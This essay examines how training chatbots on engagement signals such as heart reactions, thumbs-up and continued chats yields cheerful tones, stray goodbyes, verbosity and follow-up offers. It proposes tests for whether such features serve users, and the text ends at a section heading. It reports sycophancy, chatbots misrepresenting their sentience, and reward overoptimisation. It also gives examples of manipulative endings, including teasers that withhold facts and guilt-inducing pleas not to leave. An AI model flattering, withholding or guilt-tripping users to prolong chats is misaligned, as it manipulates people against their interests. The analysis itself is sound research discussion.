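# Follow-up suggestions, warmth and thoroughness in chatbots: when features linked to engagement serve the user

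## How engagement data come to favour warmth, long answers and follow-up offers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that developers first train to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The model can then continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on judgements about which answers are better. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid annotators compare pairs of answers and developers train a second model, the reward model, on those comparisons. The reward model scores new answers, and further training makes the language model give high-scoring kinds of answer more often.

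Companies with many users can also treat what those users do as judgements. A user may put a heart on a response, send another message, or come back the next day. A record of such behaviour becomes an engagement label when a company trains a reward model to predict it. Part of the appeal of these labels is that they cost less than annotators' judgements. They may also reflect users' tastes better, since annotators are expected to follow written guidelines and may not like the same responses as users.

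Training of this kind can make a chatbot's tone warm (friendly, encouraging or empathetic) and its answers long. It can also lead the chatbot to end its answers with follow-up suggestions, which are offers of a further step it could take. These features are engagement correlates, meaning that they appear more often where the engagement label is positive, whatever the reason. Developers often regard them as faults to train away. Before deciding whether they are faults, it helps to know how a label that describes a user's behaviour becomes a score for a piece of text.

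### From a user's action to a score

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled how engaging responses were without using annotators. They marked a response 1 if the user went on to send at least K more messages, and 0 otherwise. With K set to 2, a chat of ten responses yields eight marked 1 and two marked 0. The labels record only whether the user kept chatting, since nobody judged the responses themselves.

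The reward model takes the conversation so far and the response as input and gives out a probability p that the label is 1. Fitting means adjusting the model, over millions of such rows, to make the following quantity small, where y is the label:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Any feature of the text that helps predict y reduces the prediction error, whether or not that feature caused the user to stay.

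Irvine and colleagues then had the chatbot draft four replies at each turn and showed the user the one with the highest score. Other developers use the scores in reinforcement learning, which trains the chatbot itself to produce high-scoring replies. Both methods affect every reply, so a slight bias in the data can become a consistent pattern in the chatbot's replies.

User data also lack the paired comparisons that annotators supply. An annotator compares two answers to the same question, so the question's effect on the rating cancels out. In user data, one person's heart may follow a goodnight message and another's silence a tax question, and the developer has to fit one scale to both. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested how much the lack of pairs matters. They took a public dataset of annotators' comparisons, kept one answer from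 each pair at random, labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not, and fitted a reward model to the result. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer dropped by only 3%. This is reassuring about the method, but less so about real user data. Because the selection was random, every question had an even chance of being labelled 1, so the kind of question could not predict the label, whereas in a live product it can.

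### Credit for a session or a return visit

A return visit can't be attributed to any single response, so the simplest solution is to give every response in the session the same credit. Two papers from 2026 describe the problems with this approach. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) deals with chatbots that complete a task over several exchanges and receive one reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The usual training method subtracts the average reward of several attempts at the same task, divides by their spread, and applies the result to everything the chatbot wrote. A useful question to the user, a mistake, and the repair of that mistake all get equal credit. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, nothing gets credit. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotionally difficult conversations, describes the same problem, with replies that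 soothe a person getting the same credit as replies that upset them.

Suppose a user asks which papers a visa needs and gets a list with one missing. The user points this out, receives an apology and a full list, and returns the next day. Because the user returned, the incomplete list, the apology and the full list all count as successes. Over many conversations some of this error averages out, but only to the extent that good and bad replies occur in different sessions.

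*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) splits one score for a whole conversation into credit for single turns, using cues the user gives along the way. *EIBench* adds a reward for each turn based on how a simulated user's mood changes. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) fits one model to 39 kinds of user behaviour and tests how well each predicted behaviour separates candidate replies. Most of the team works at Slingshot AI, which sells the mental-health chatbot they studied. Predicted return visits barely separated the replies, giving the chosen reply a median advantage of 0.010, compared with 0.140 for a weighted mixture of signals.

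Han and colleagues likewise warn that very long-term signals such as retention are hard to model. So a company that wants users to return will tend to train on more immediate signals, such as reactions, agreement or the next message, and the chatbot will acquire whatever traits go with them.

### Helping, hooking and keeping company

If a chatbot's responses get another message more often when they end with a follow-up suggestion, the suggestion may be helping users by offering the next step they wanted. It may instead hint at something the chatbot could simply have said, so that users reply to get it. Or it may have no effect, and the correlation may arise because chatbots make such offers mostly in long planning chats that would have continued anyway.

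A feature's correlation with engagement is spurious in the strict sense only when the two merely co-occur, so that removing the feature would not change the user's behaviour. Features that help users and features that hook them both change behaviour. A developer can address co-occurrence by improving the data, for instance by comparing responses within the same kind of conversation. Cleaner data on the same label will not fix hooking, because the label correctly records an effect that nobody should want, so the developer needs a different target. Features that help should not be penalised, because their correlation with engagement reflects a benefit to the user.

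Observational data rarely show which reason applies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines logs from people who in some cases exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. Its regression predicts how many messages remain in a conversation from the content of the current message, controlling for how far along the conversation is. After a message that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average, and after one in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, more than 50% longer. The romantic finding may reflect existing attachment rather than the chatbot hooking the user, because the romantic messages include the user's own, and a person who is already attached will both write them and keep writing.

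Randomly assigning users to versions of a chatbot with and without a feature would show whether the feature makes chats longer or merely occurs alongside longer chats. But chats would grow longer whether the feature helped users or hooked them, so a developer also needs to test what users gained.

### Love reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues' study is the most detailed public account of a large company training an assistant on user reactions. Meta AI users can hold a finger on a response and choose a heart (a "Love reaction"). Only about 0.1% of responses get one, but the team chose this signal because there were enough hearts in total, they were hard to misread, and they correlated with retention, defined as activity between days 8 and 14 after a user's first day. In a regression with controls such as the number of first-day prompts, users whose first-day share of hearts was ten percentage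 points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

Contented users both react and return, so these ratios do not show that earning more hearts would bring users back. The ratios are also for a ten-point increase, or one extra heart in every ten responses, whereas the strongest version in the later live test raised the share of responses given a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if the regression were wholly causal, an increase of that size would raise the odds of retention by roughly 0.02%.

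The team built the reward model, P[Love], from an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. They trained it on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of history, and raised the share of responses with a Love reaction to 10%. Given one loved and one unloved response at random, the model scored the loved one higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate of Love reactions. It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and the team judged it useful mainly for tone and style.

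They then trained three versions of the same chatbot that differed only in the weight on P[Love]. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 on a safety reward model. In the live test, users got one of the three at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
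| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions at the end | – | about half | about half |
| Response length against baseline | – | +1% | −2% |

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. They measured these with a helpfulness reward model fitted to annotators' comparisons, and no users rated helpfulness. Comparisons determine the differences between scores but not the zero point, so the percentages show little beyond which version lost more. The team attributes the losses to training effort spent on Love that was no longer available for helpfulness. If so, the losses are not evidence that a warm tone makes answers worse.

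Most visibly, responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and an independent sentiment classifier's scores also showed the change in tone. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Because the test assigned users to versions at random, the increase in love reactions can be attributed to the new training, but the test does not show how much of it was due to warmth alone or whether users were better off.

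The rise in "bye" is a clear case of co-occurrence. Users tend to leave a heart as a closing gesture, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have one. Optimising for hearts therefore trained the models to say goodbye even when the conversation wasn't ending. One trained version answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day, and the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. The loss of follow-up questions has the same cause, since they keep a conversation open and hearts arrive when it closes. In one published pair of replies to an unhappy user, the baseline asks what is wrong, while the reply with the higher P[Love] score drops the question and offers a list of resources.

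Answer length hardly changed, but the team had guarded against a change by checking in advance that P[Love] scores had little correlation with length. Without that check, training on the same heart reactions might have produced longer answers. To address the goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding Love only where helpfulness stays high, instead of using a weighted sum, but they leave testing this to later work.

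### Thumbs-up and continued chats in CharacterFlywheel

Meta's other published attempt concerns a different product, the AI characters that users create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind these characters, eight of which Meta released to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. A week-long randomised test compared each release with its predecessor on two measures. Breadth was roughly the share of the week's periods in which a user engaged, and depth was the amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Seven of the eight releases raised both, by as much as 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Some of the gain came from a new ability to send images.

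The principal reward model was based on trained annotators' rankings of how engaging responses were. Models of user behaviour had a supporting role, because Nie and colleagues thought behavioural data too noisy, even after heavy filtering, to be given a larger one.

The one failure was version 12, which left breadth flat (+0.05%) and cut depth by 2.9%. Before release, the reward model fitted to user traffic had scored its responses above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, fitted to conversations inside the company, put the figure at 43.7%. The paper concludes that training had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of response that the reward model could no longer score reliably. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. This rule is based on a single bad release, but the gap between the two scores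 was wide and users' behaviour contradicted the higher one.

The team also fitted models to five user signals and kept two, thumbs-up and whether the user continued within ten minutes. In a small study, both agreed well with the annotator-based model, but Nie and colleagues judged such models unfit for direct optimisation for reasons of timing and context.

They noticed that users seldom give a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, even when the chatbot needs the answer to do the task well. Users react instead to the concrete answer at the end, so a reward model fitted to thumbs-up scored verbose answers above clarifying questions. This is the credit problem again, since the question may be what made the answer good. They also noticed that users gave a thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where flattery and good wishes are common, and linked this to the sycophancy (flattery or agreement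 at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests) that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

Two further biases had little to do with the response itself. The ratio of positive to negative labels varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image requests, that a reward model could do well by recognising the use. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. The paper gives no figures for any of the four biases, so their relative size is unknown. Because of these biases, Meta kept the user-signal models as one of several scores for choosing which candidate responses go into the training data, and left them out of reinforcement learning.

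### Different signals, different habits

Heart reactions on Meta AI favoured cheerfulness and farewells but did not affect length. Thumbs-up reactions to Meta's characters were associated with wordiness and flattering endings. Both signals disfavoured questions, probably because people react when they have finished what they came to do. Neither signal alone produces warmth, length and follow-up offers together, so a developer who finds one of these traits in a chatbot should check which signal was used before deciding what the trait means.

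In the most direct comparison, a month-long live test of reward models with different targets, Irvine and colleagues found that the target that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. The model that predicted whether the chat would continue lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised day-30 retention by 12.1%. The model that predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new version lengthened conversations by 3.6% and raised retention by 24.7%. Requiring both lengthened conversations by 16.8% and raised retention by 30.3%.

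Zhu and colleagues found similar contrasts, though with simulated users. Choosing replies that predicted agreement made the simulated users agree more, write less and express fewer insights. Choosing replies that drew longer messages from them raised signs of distress and produced rumination. The team tested only a mixture of 26 signals on real people, and it raised next-day return by 2.15 percentage points. They also used full reinforcement learning on that mixture, but tested this version only in simulation. The average reply grew from 116 words to 253 with little added content, although all 26 signals describe the user's behaviour, not the length of replies.

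No study here examined how a "user continued" label affects follow-up offers, so what follows is reasoning rather than a finding. The last response in a chat always scores 0 under that label, so a goodbye counts as a failure, whereas under hearts it counts as a success. Any response that draws a reply scores 1. This includes useful offers and clarifying questions, but also teasers (follow-ups that hold back what the chatbot could have said), errors the user has to correct, answers that stop halfway and pleas not to leave. A complete answer that lets the user close the app scores 0. Training on this label would probably bring back the closing questions that hearts removed, both good and bad.

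Developers can solve part of this problem by reading the user's next message instead of only recording that it was sent. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorted 10,000 follow-up messages from a public collection of chats and found that about 82% expressed no clear view of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Some of the negative messages were complaints about correct refusals, a bias that Han and colleagues also found in heart reactions. When Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such labels in a set of 186,000, accuracy on a test of justified refusals rose from 28.5% to 90.4%, so a small share of misleading labels can determine how a reward model treats a whole class of response. Because praise was scarce, they also counted engaged follow-up questions as approval. This is often right, but a user may ask a further question because the answer was interesting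 or because it left out what they had asked for, and both can be labelled as approval.

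## Tests for whether a feature serves the user

Even a well-cleaned engagement label describes only what users did, and people often do things they would rather not have done. To decide whether a feature serves users, a developer needs other evidence. Six tests are worth considering:

- whether users would approve of the feature once they understood it
- whether they finished what they came for, and no later than they would have without it
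- whether the chatbot withheld anything
- whether users can easily decline the feature
- whether it meets a need they already had
- whether their lives outside the chat gain or lose

Each test gives the wrong answer in some cases. Several do so for the same reason that behaviour misleads, so this section starts with that reason.

### Why more use can mean more welfare or less

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host. A guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away, so a host who always refills it will sometimes make things worse. Refilling a bowl of salad is usually fine.

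Kleinberg and colleagues model feeds of posts and videos, giving each user two decision systems. System 1 is impulsive. If the current item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app, and whether to stay when the current item doesn't appeal to system 1. The researchers treat system 2's preferences as what the person really wants, so they count only its gains as welfare.

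Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still has a use for another.
- p is the probability that an item triggers system 1, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. While system 2 still benefits, each item brings a net gain of v − W, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user has had enough but stays for as long as system 1 keeps responding. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs the user W. Adding the phases gives:

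expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first formula gives a negative value, the user doesn't open the app. The made-up product versions below, all with W set to 1, show how the two quantities can diverge.

| Version | v | q | p | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
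| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Helps faster | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The second and third versions both double the length of a session, but the second doubles the user's welfare and the third reduces it to zero. A company that sees only session lengths can't tell which it has built. If the company makes the third version slightly more moreish, the user stops opening the app and the session length drops from 10 to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that when only moreishness changes, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no welfare. The fourth version involves no impulse, and it has the shortest sessions in the table while its welfare is as high as any. A chatbot that solves a problem in two exchanges instead of five is like the fourth version.

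Moreishness can help the user, because content that is hard to put down may also be worth more. Suppose v rises by 0.8 for each unit of p. From the same starting point, welfare climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 0 when p is about 0.9, which is also where sessions are longest. In general, some moreishness helps the user if the extra value per unit of p exceeds W(1 − q), which is 0.2 here. A developer who penalised everything that tempts people to continue would therefore lose some benefits.

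In a chat, unlike a feed, the user normally has to write something to continue, which gives system 2 more opportunity to influence that choice. A follow-up suggestion that needs only a "yes" makes a chat more like a feed. The model also assumes that users can judge roughly how much they will gain from a visit, which is doubtful for someone who has just started using a chatbot for advice or company.

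### Would users approve if they knew how it worked?

Reflective endorsement is the approval a user would give to an influence after learning how it works and thinking it over. It's the most direct test of a user's system 2 judgment. Ordinary ratings don't measure it, since someone who likes a reply rarely knows why the chatbot wrote it that way. A developer could, for instance, tell a sample of users that the chatbot ends its answers with a question because people who see one send more messages. They could then try versions with and without the question for a few weeks and choose which to keep.

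*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how its chatbot Claude should behave, contains a version of this test. By this test, relying on Claude is acceptable if the user would still approve of it after thinking it over. A person who needs some code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who makes the same request and has said they want to become a better programmer may not be.

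A user's approval of a feature is unreliable evidence when the feature changes the user's judgement of it. According to the Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Stanford researchers reported such a case in *Science* in 2026. People who received sycophantic answers about a personal conflict trusted those answers more and said they were more likely to come back with similar questions. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise. Telling users how the feature works might not help much, because a user who learns that the chatbot agrees with nearly everyone can still believe that it was right to agree with them.

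A deeper objection is that tastes adapt to the product. People who have used a very chatty assistant for a year may find a concise one cold, and their preference for the chatty one, however sincere and informed, would come partly from using it. Philosophers call this the problem of adaptive preferences, in which people come to want what their circumstances offer them. A user's approval is weak evidence that a product is good if the product has shaped that user's tastes.

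Some experimental evidence suggests that approval of a feature shifts with use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from relationship-avoiding (cold and formal) to strongly relationship-seeking (inviting a personal bond). After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen slightly and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen by about as much. These are ratings rather than considered endorsements,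 but they suggest that a developer who asks users about the same feature on the first day and a month later will get noticeably different answers.

It is unclear when to ask users whether they endorse a feature. On the first day they don't yet know what it is like to live with, and a month later they have got used to it. Asking people who have spent time with both versions, in random order, is better, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because adaptation is sometimes good. Someone who takes up the piano on a friend's advice may come to love it, and it would be odd to dismiss that love because the piano caused it. Adaptation seems to be good when the person would approve of the process that changed them, but that approval would come from the same changed person. So endorsement needs an outside check, such as a measurement of what the user gained.

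### Did the user finish what they came for?

This test compares a chatbot with the feature to the same chatbot without it, and measures whether users got what they wanted and how long it took. If someone asks which documents a visa requires, the developer can check whether the chatbot's list was complete, how many exchanges it took, and whether the user had to come back the next day with the same question. Users have to be randomly assigned to the two versions, because otherwise people with harder tasks, who will take longer, may also see the feature more often.

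A test for delay should measure the time until the user has what they came for, rather than the time until they close the app. If a user asks which documents an application requires, a chatbot that gives the full list and then offers to draft the application letter hasn't delayed them, even if they accept and the chat doubles in length. A chatbot that first asks three questions about travel plans has delayed them if the list doesn't depend on the answers.

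Many chats have no task to finish, because people also talk to chatbots for amusement, for company or out of idle curiosity about something like volcanoes. Learning is a harder case because the slower route can be better. For example, the quickest way to finish a maths exercise is to be told the answer. Users who give up in frustration also leave early, so shorter chats are evidence in a feature's favour only among people who got what they wanted.

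### Withholding, refusal and manufactured needs

Finishing and endorsement concern what a feature does for users. A developer can also look at how the feature influences them, which philosophical accounts of manipulation address. In their work on online manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. Persuasion openly offers reasons and coercion openly removes acceptable options, whereas manipulation depends on the target not noticing.

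This account fits a chatbot that withholds information, because the user doesn't know the information was available. But the account treats manipulation as intentional, and perhaps nobody at the company intended the withholding. The habit may have come from training on an engagement label. This makes little difference to the user, and once the company notices the habit and decides to keep it, the influence is intentional. The account also fits poorly when a chatbot makes users feel guilty by saying it will be lonely if they leave. Nothing is hidden, and users may see exactly what is going on and still feel bad about leaving. A test for hiddenness therefore needs other tests alongside it.

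**Was anything withheld?** A feature may not serve the user if the chatbot could already have given what it is now hinting at. A developer can often check this from the transcript alone, by seeing whether the next reply contains anything the chatbot didn't have one message earlier. This test can give the wrong result in teaching. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, includes an example in which a developer has set up a maths tutor to give hints instead of solutions. The student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. In the response that OpenAI approves, the tutor offers to work through the problem together and asks how the student would turn the description of a garden into an equation. The tutor is withholding the answer against the student's wishes at that moment, but the student is probably better off. The test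 should therefore be whether the withholding serves a purpose that the user has, or would accept, or only prolongs the chat.

**Is the feature easy to decline?** A developer can count the steps it takes to turn a feature off and look at what happens after a user says no. If the offer comes back two messages later, or the chatbot's tone turns cool, the feature is hard to decline. But a feature can pass this test and still be hard to stop using, just as it is easy to refuse one potato chip but hard to stop eating them. In the model, too, the user could leave after any item, but system 1 moves on to the next one before system 2 considers whether to stop. The test can also fail a feature that serves the user. For example, a chatbot that gives a crisis line to someone who mentions suicide rightly offers no way to opt out beforehand.

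**Does the feature meet a need or create one?** A developer can check whether the user mentioned the need before the chatbot did, and whether the desire goes away once the chatbot satisfies it. In a worrying result from Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on the 100-point scale, and this sadness grew over the month. Over the same weeks, people's feeling of being understood declined. It declined faster with the relationship-seeking versions, though it stayed higher on average than with the cold ones. People did not find the relationship-seeking versions any more helpful. Psychologists distinguish wanting a thing from liking it, and a feature that increases the wanting while the liking falls may well have created a need that it doesn't meet.

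But good teachers and good books often create needs. Someone who asks when a comet will be visible and ends the evening wanting to buy a telescope has a new desire, and may be glad of it. A lonely person's need for company is real before they open the app, but a chatbot can still exploit it. So the origin of a need is a reason to look more closely at a feature, and is rarely enough to condemn it.

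### Does life outside the chat gain or lose?

The last test is whether the feature makes users sleep, work and get on with other people better or worse. It needs randomised trials that last weeks or months and use measurements taken outside the product. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health from four weeks of chatbot use. That is not evidence of harm, and four weeks is a short time to change someone's social life.

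Trials that measure wellbeing are too coarse to test most features. No trial of a realistic size will detect what a suggested side dish does to a person's wellbeing, so the lack of a measurable gain can't count against the suggestion. The results also depend on what the chat replaces. An hour a day with a chatbot may come out of time with friends or television, and for someone who is housebound with few visitors it may replace nothing of value. A developer that treats time in the chat as time lost to real life is imposing a view of how people ought to live.

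### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) combines two standards. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for", and adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The two standards are compatible, since a useful tool may get many short visits. But whether a user finished is fairly direct evidence of benefit, while a return visit is weaker evidence. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so a return shows only that the user expects to gain something. A user whose welfare is just above zero keeps returning, as does one whose welfare is ten.

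A user's return is even weaker evidence when the user misjudges the gain, as the people in the *Science* study may have done. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem in the same post. An update earlier in 2025 had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and the company says it withdrew the update and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, beyond whether users liked an answer at the time. It also argues that its goals are aligned with its users', because people who get real help will want to subscribe. Even if that is right, aligned goals may not be enough. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that aims only at its users' welfare, and it still goes wrong when it can see only their behaviour.

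The *Model Spec* sets limits instead of measures of success. The "No other objectives" principle in the October 2025 version forbids the assistant to pursue goals, such as revenue or upselling, that its instructions don't entail. In one example, a user who is short of money and needs only light help asks about upgrading, and OpenAI wants the assistant to point out that the free plan may be enough. Another principle forbids relationships that undermine the user's capacity or desire for human relationships. Both are "root" rules, which neither users nor companies building on the model can override. OpenAI has since added principles for users aged 13 to 17, announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

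The list of forbidden goals in the October version doesn't mention time spent in the product. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post from March, describes the same principle as a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This extension is useful because it covers the company's own choice of training target. A chatbot that has learned from an engagement label to end replies with questions isn't pursuing engagement as a goal in any ordinary sense, so a rule about the assistant's goals alone might never apply to it. However, applying the term "non-beneficial" requires someone to decide which extra minutes benefited the user, and the post gives no method for doing so.

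Anthropic comes closer to stating a test. It says Claude should not encourage people to use it or rely on it more than is good for them, and should appeal to them as a good friend who wants them to do well would. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. This standard depends on why people return, while OpenAI's post counts the return visit itself. Anthropic's distinction is better but much harder to measure, since a log doesn't show why someone came back. Anthropic also says that paternalism and moralising are disrespectful, so a chatbot shouldn't respond to the worry about engagement by lecturing people on how they spend their time.

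These are all statements of intent. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic says Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

### A language-practice chatbot

Suppose a woman practises Spanish with a chatbot so that she can talk to her partner's parents. When she signs up, she agrees to a reminder every evening at seven. After each session, the chatbot writes a short, encouraging recap of what she did well. The table applies the six tests to both features.

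| Test | Daily reminder | Encouraging recap |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Probably passes, since she chose it in advance to get past her evening reluctance | Probably passes, unless she learns that the praise is the same however she performs |
| Finishing | Passes if she reaches a given speaking level sooner | Fails if praise keeps her on exercises she has already mastered |
| Withholding | Fails if it hints at a result she must open the app to see | Fails if it leaves out mistakes she keeps making |
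| Declining | Passes if one tap in the message turns it off | Passes, since she can close the app |
| Need | Passes while she practises in order to learn | Uncertain, since she may come to practise for the praise |
| Life outside | Gains if she talks to the parents more, loses if practice replaces those calls | The same, and a recap could suggest a phrase to try on the next call |

Most of these entries depend on facts the company would have to find out. It could randomly assign learners to get the reminder, the recap, both or neither. After three months, an examiner who doesn't know which group each learner was in could test their speaking, and the company could ask learners how often they had used their Spanish with other people. Counting practice sessions would show very little about whether the features help learners, because a reminder would almost certainly increase them.

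The reminder also complicates the argument for counting return visits. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a visit is informative because system 2 chose it, but some visits will start with an impulsive tap on the seven o'clock notification. However, the only impulse in the model is to keep going, and this learner's impulse after a long day is to skip practice. The reminder may help her overcome that impulse and act on her wish to learn. This could be tested by making reminders lapse after a month unless the learner renews them from a settings page at a time of her choosing. People who found them useful would have a reason to renew, and people who had only been reacting to them might let them lapse, although some people would just forget to renew.

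### When the tests give different answers

Now suppose the company adds a streak, a count of consecutive days of practice. The learner enjoys it, knows why it is there and could turn it off. She practises more and speaks a little better. But one evening, while visiting her partner's parents, the people she was learning Spanish to talk to, she leaves the table just before midnight to avoid losing a 200-day streak. The streak does well on the tests of endorsement, finishing and declining. However, the app created her need to protect the streak, and that evening it took time from her life outside the app.

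The recap can produce the opposite conflict. If the company makes the chatbot list her recurring mistakes, she may like the recaps less but learn faster. Her lower approval at the time would count against the change, even though her speaking test results would support it.

It is reasonable to test first whether the chatbot withholds information and whether users can decline the feature. These tests are the easiest to apply, because the developer can read the transcripts and try the off switch. Failures are usually easy to fix without losing the benefit. For example, the reminder still works without its teasing hint. These tests also have to come first because users' approval and continued use show little if users don't know what the chatbot held back or couldn't say no. The exceptions are withholding that serves the user's own purpose, as in tutoring, and urgent safety information.

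The next test is the feature's measured effect on the user. When a chat involves a task, this mainly means whether the person finished it and how soon. Features that offer company or emotional support often have no task to finish, so effects on the person's life outside the chat should carry more weight. The streak falls somewhere between the two, since it is part of a learning product but influences the learner every day. The question about created needs helps decide how much of this evidence to collect. A feature that works through guilt or loneliness deserves a long trial, which would be unnecessary for an offer to convert a recipe to metric units.

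The test of whether users endorse a feature comes after the test of its effects, because they can't give informed approval until they know what it does to them. For example, the company could tell a language learner that people with streaks practise 40% more and speak slightly better, but that a fifth of them say they have cut short time with family to keep a streak going (both figures are invented). If she still wants the streak, she should have it. She may care about fun as much as fluency, and the measurements are supposed to serve her goals.

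This final say has one limit. When a feature works by changing the judgement that the developer is consulting, as flattery does and attachment to a chatbot may, approval from the people it influences shouldn't outweigh measured harm. The limit should be narrow, because a company could otherwise use it to dismiss any preference it found inconvenient. A developer who invokes it should have evidence that the feature shifts people's judgement, such as a trial like Kirk and colleagues', not just a suspicion that users are wrong to like something.

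Session length and return visits rank last among these tests, but an unexplained jump in either is a good reason to run the others. If a new version lengthens chats, but users neither finish more of their tasks nor choose to keep the feature once they know how it works, the developer has a strong case for changing it.

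## Judging follow-up suggestions

An engagement label that records only whether the user replied is especially misleading for follow-up suggestions, because it counts any ending that draws a reply as a success. That ending might be a question the chatbot needs answered, an offer of more work, a hint at something it held back, or a plea not to leave. These endings also look alike in the text, since they come last and are often phrased as questions.

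### Four endings to one answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paint a bedroom needs, and it replies that a 4 by 3 metre room with walls 2.4 metres high takes 5 to 6 litres for two coats. The chatbot could then end in any of the ways below. The last one comes after the user has said thanks and goodbye.

| Kind | Ending | Result on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "What size is your room? Then I can give you an exact amount." | Passes, since the chatbot can't know the size, the user can ignore the question, and a reply brings a better answer |
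| Offer of a next step | "I can also work out the paint for the ceiling." | Passes, since the answer is complete without it and the user can decline by saying nothing |
| Teaser | "One thing makes a lot of people run out halfway. Want to know what it is?" | Fails on withholding, and on finishing if the user needs to know |
| Delayed goodbye | "Leaving already? I was hoping we'd choose the colour together." | Fails on declining, since the user has already ended the chat, and on need, since it makes the user feel guilty and then offers relief |

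The clarifying question passes partly because it comes after a rough figure, so a user who only wanted to know whether to buy one tin or two can stop reading. Asking for the size first would have delayed that user. The user's answer also has to change what the chatbot says next. A reviewer can check this by writing the chatbot's reply to each of two likely answers. If the replies are the same, as they would be if the chatbot had asked what furniture was going in the room, it had no need to ask. If they differ but both fit in a sentence, the chatbot could have given both instead of asking.

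The offer passes because the ceiling is extra work that only some users want, and including it in every reply would be padding for the others. An offer turns into a teaser as the thing on offer gets shorter and closer to the question. Suppose the teaser withholds the fact that bare plaster soaks up more paint. Stating that fact takes fewer words than hinting at it, and a user with bare plaster will buy too little paint without it. As a rough rule, the chatbot should include anything that bears on the question and takes no more text than the offer would.

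Teasers are sometimes legitimate, and so is interrupting a user who is leaving. In a storytelling game, a cliffhanger is part of what the user came for. If a chatbot learned earlier in the chat that the user plans to sand old woodwork, it should mention that old paint can contain lead, even if the user has already said goodbye. That message might also begin "before you go", but it gives the information in full and asks for nothing in return.

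### What clarifying questions add

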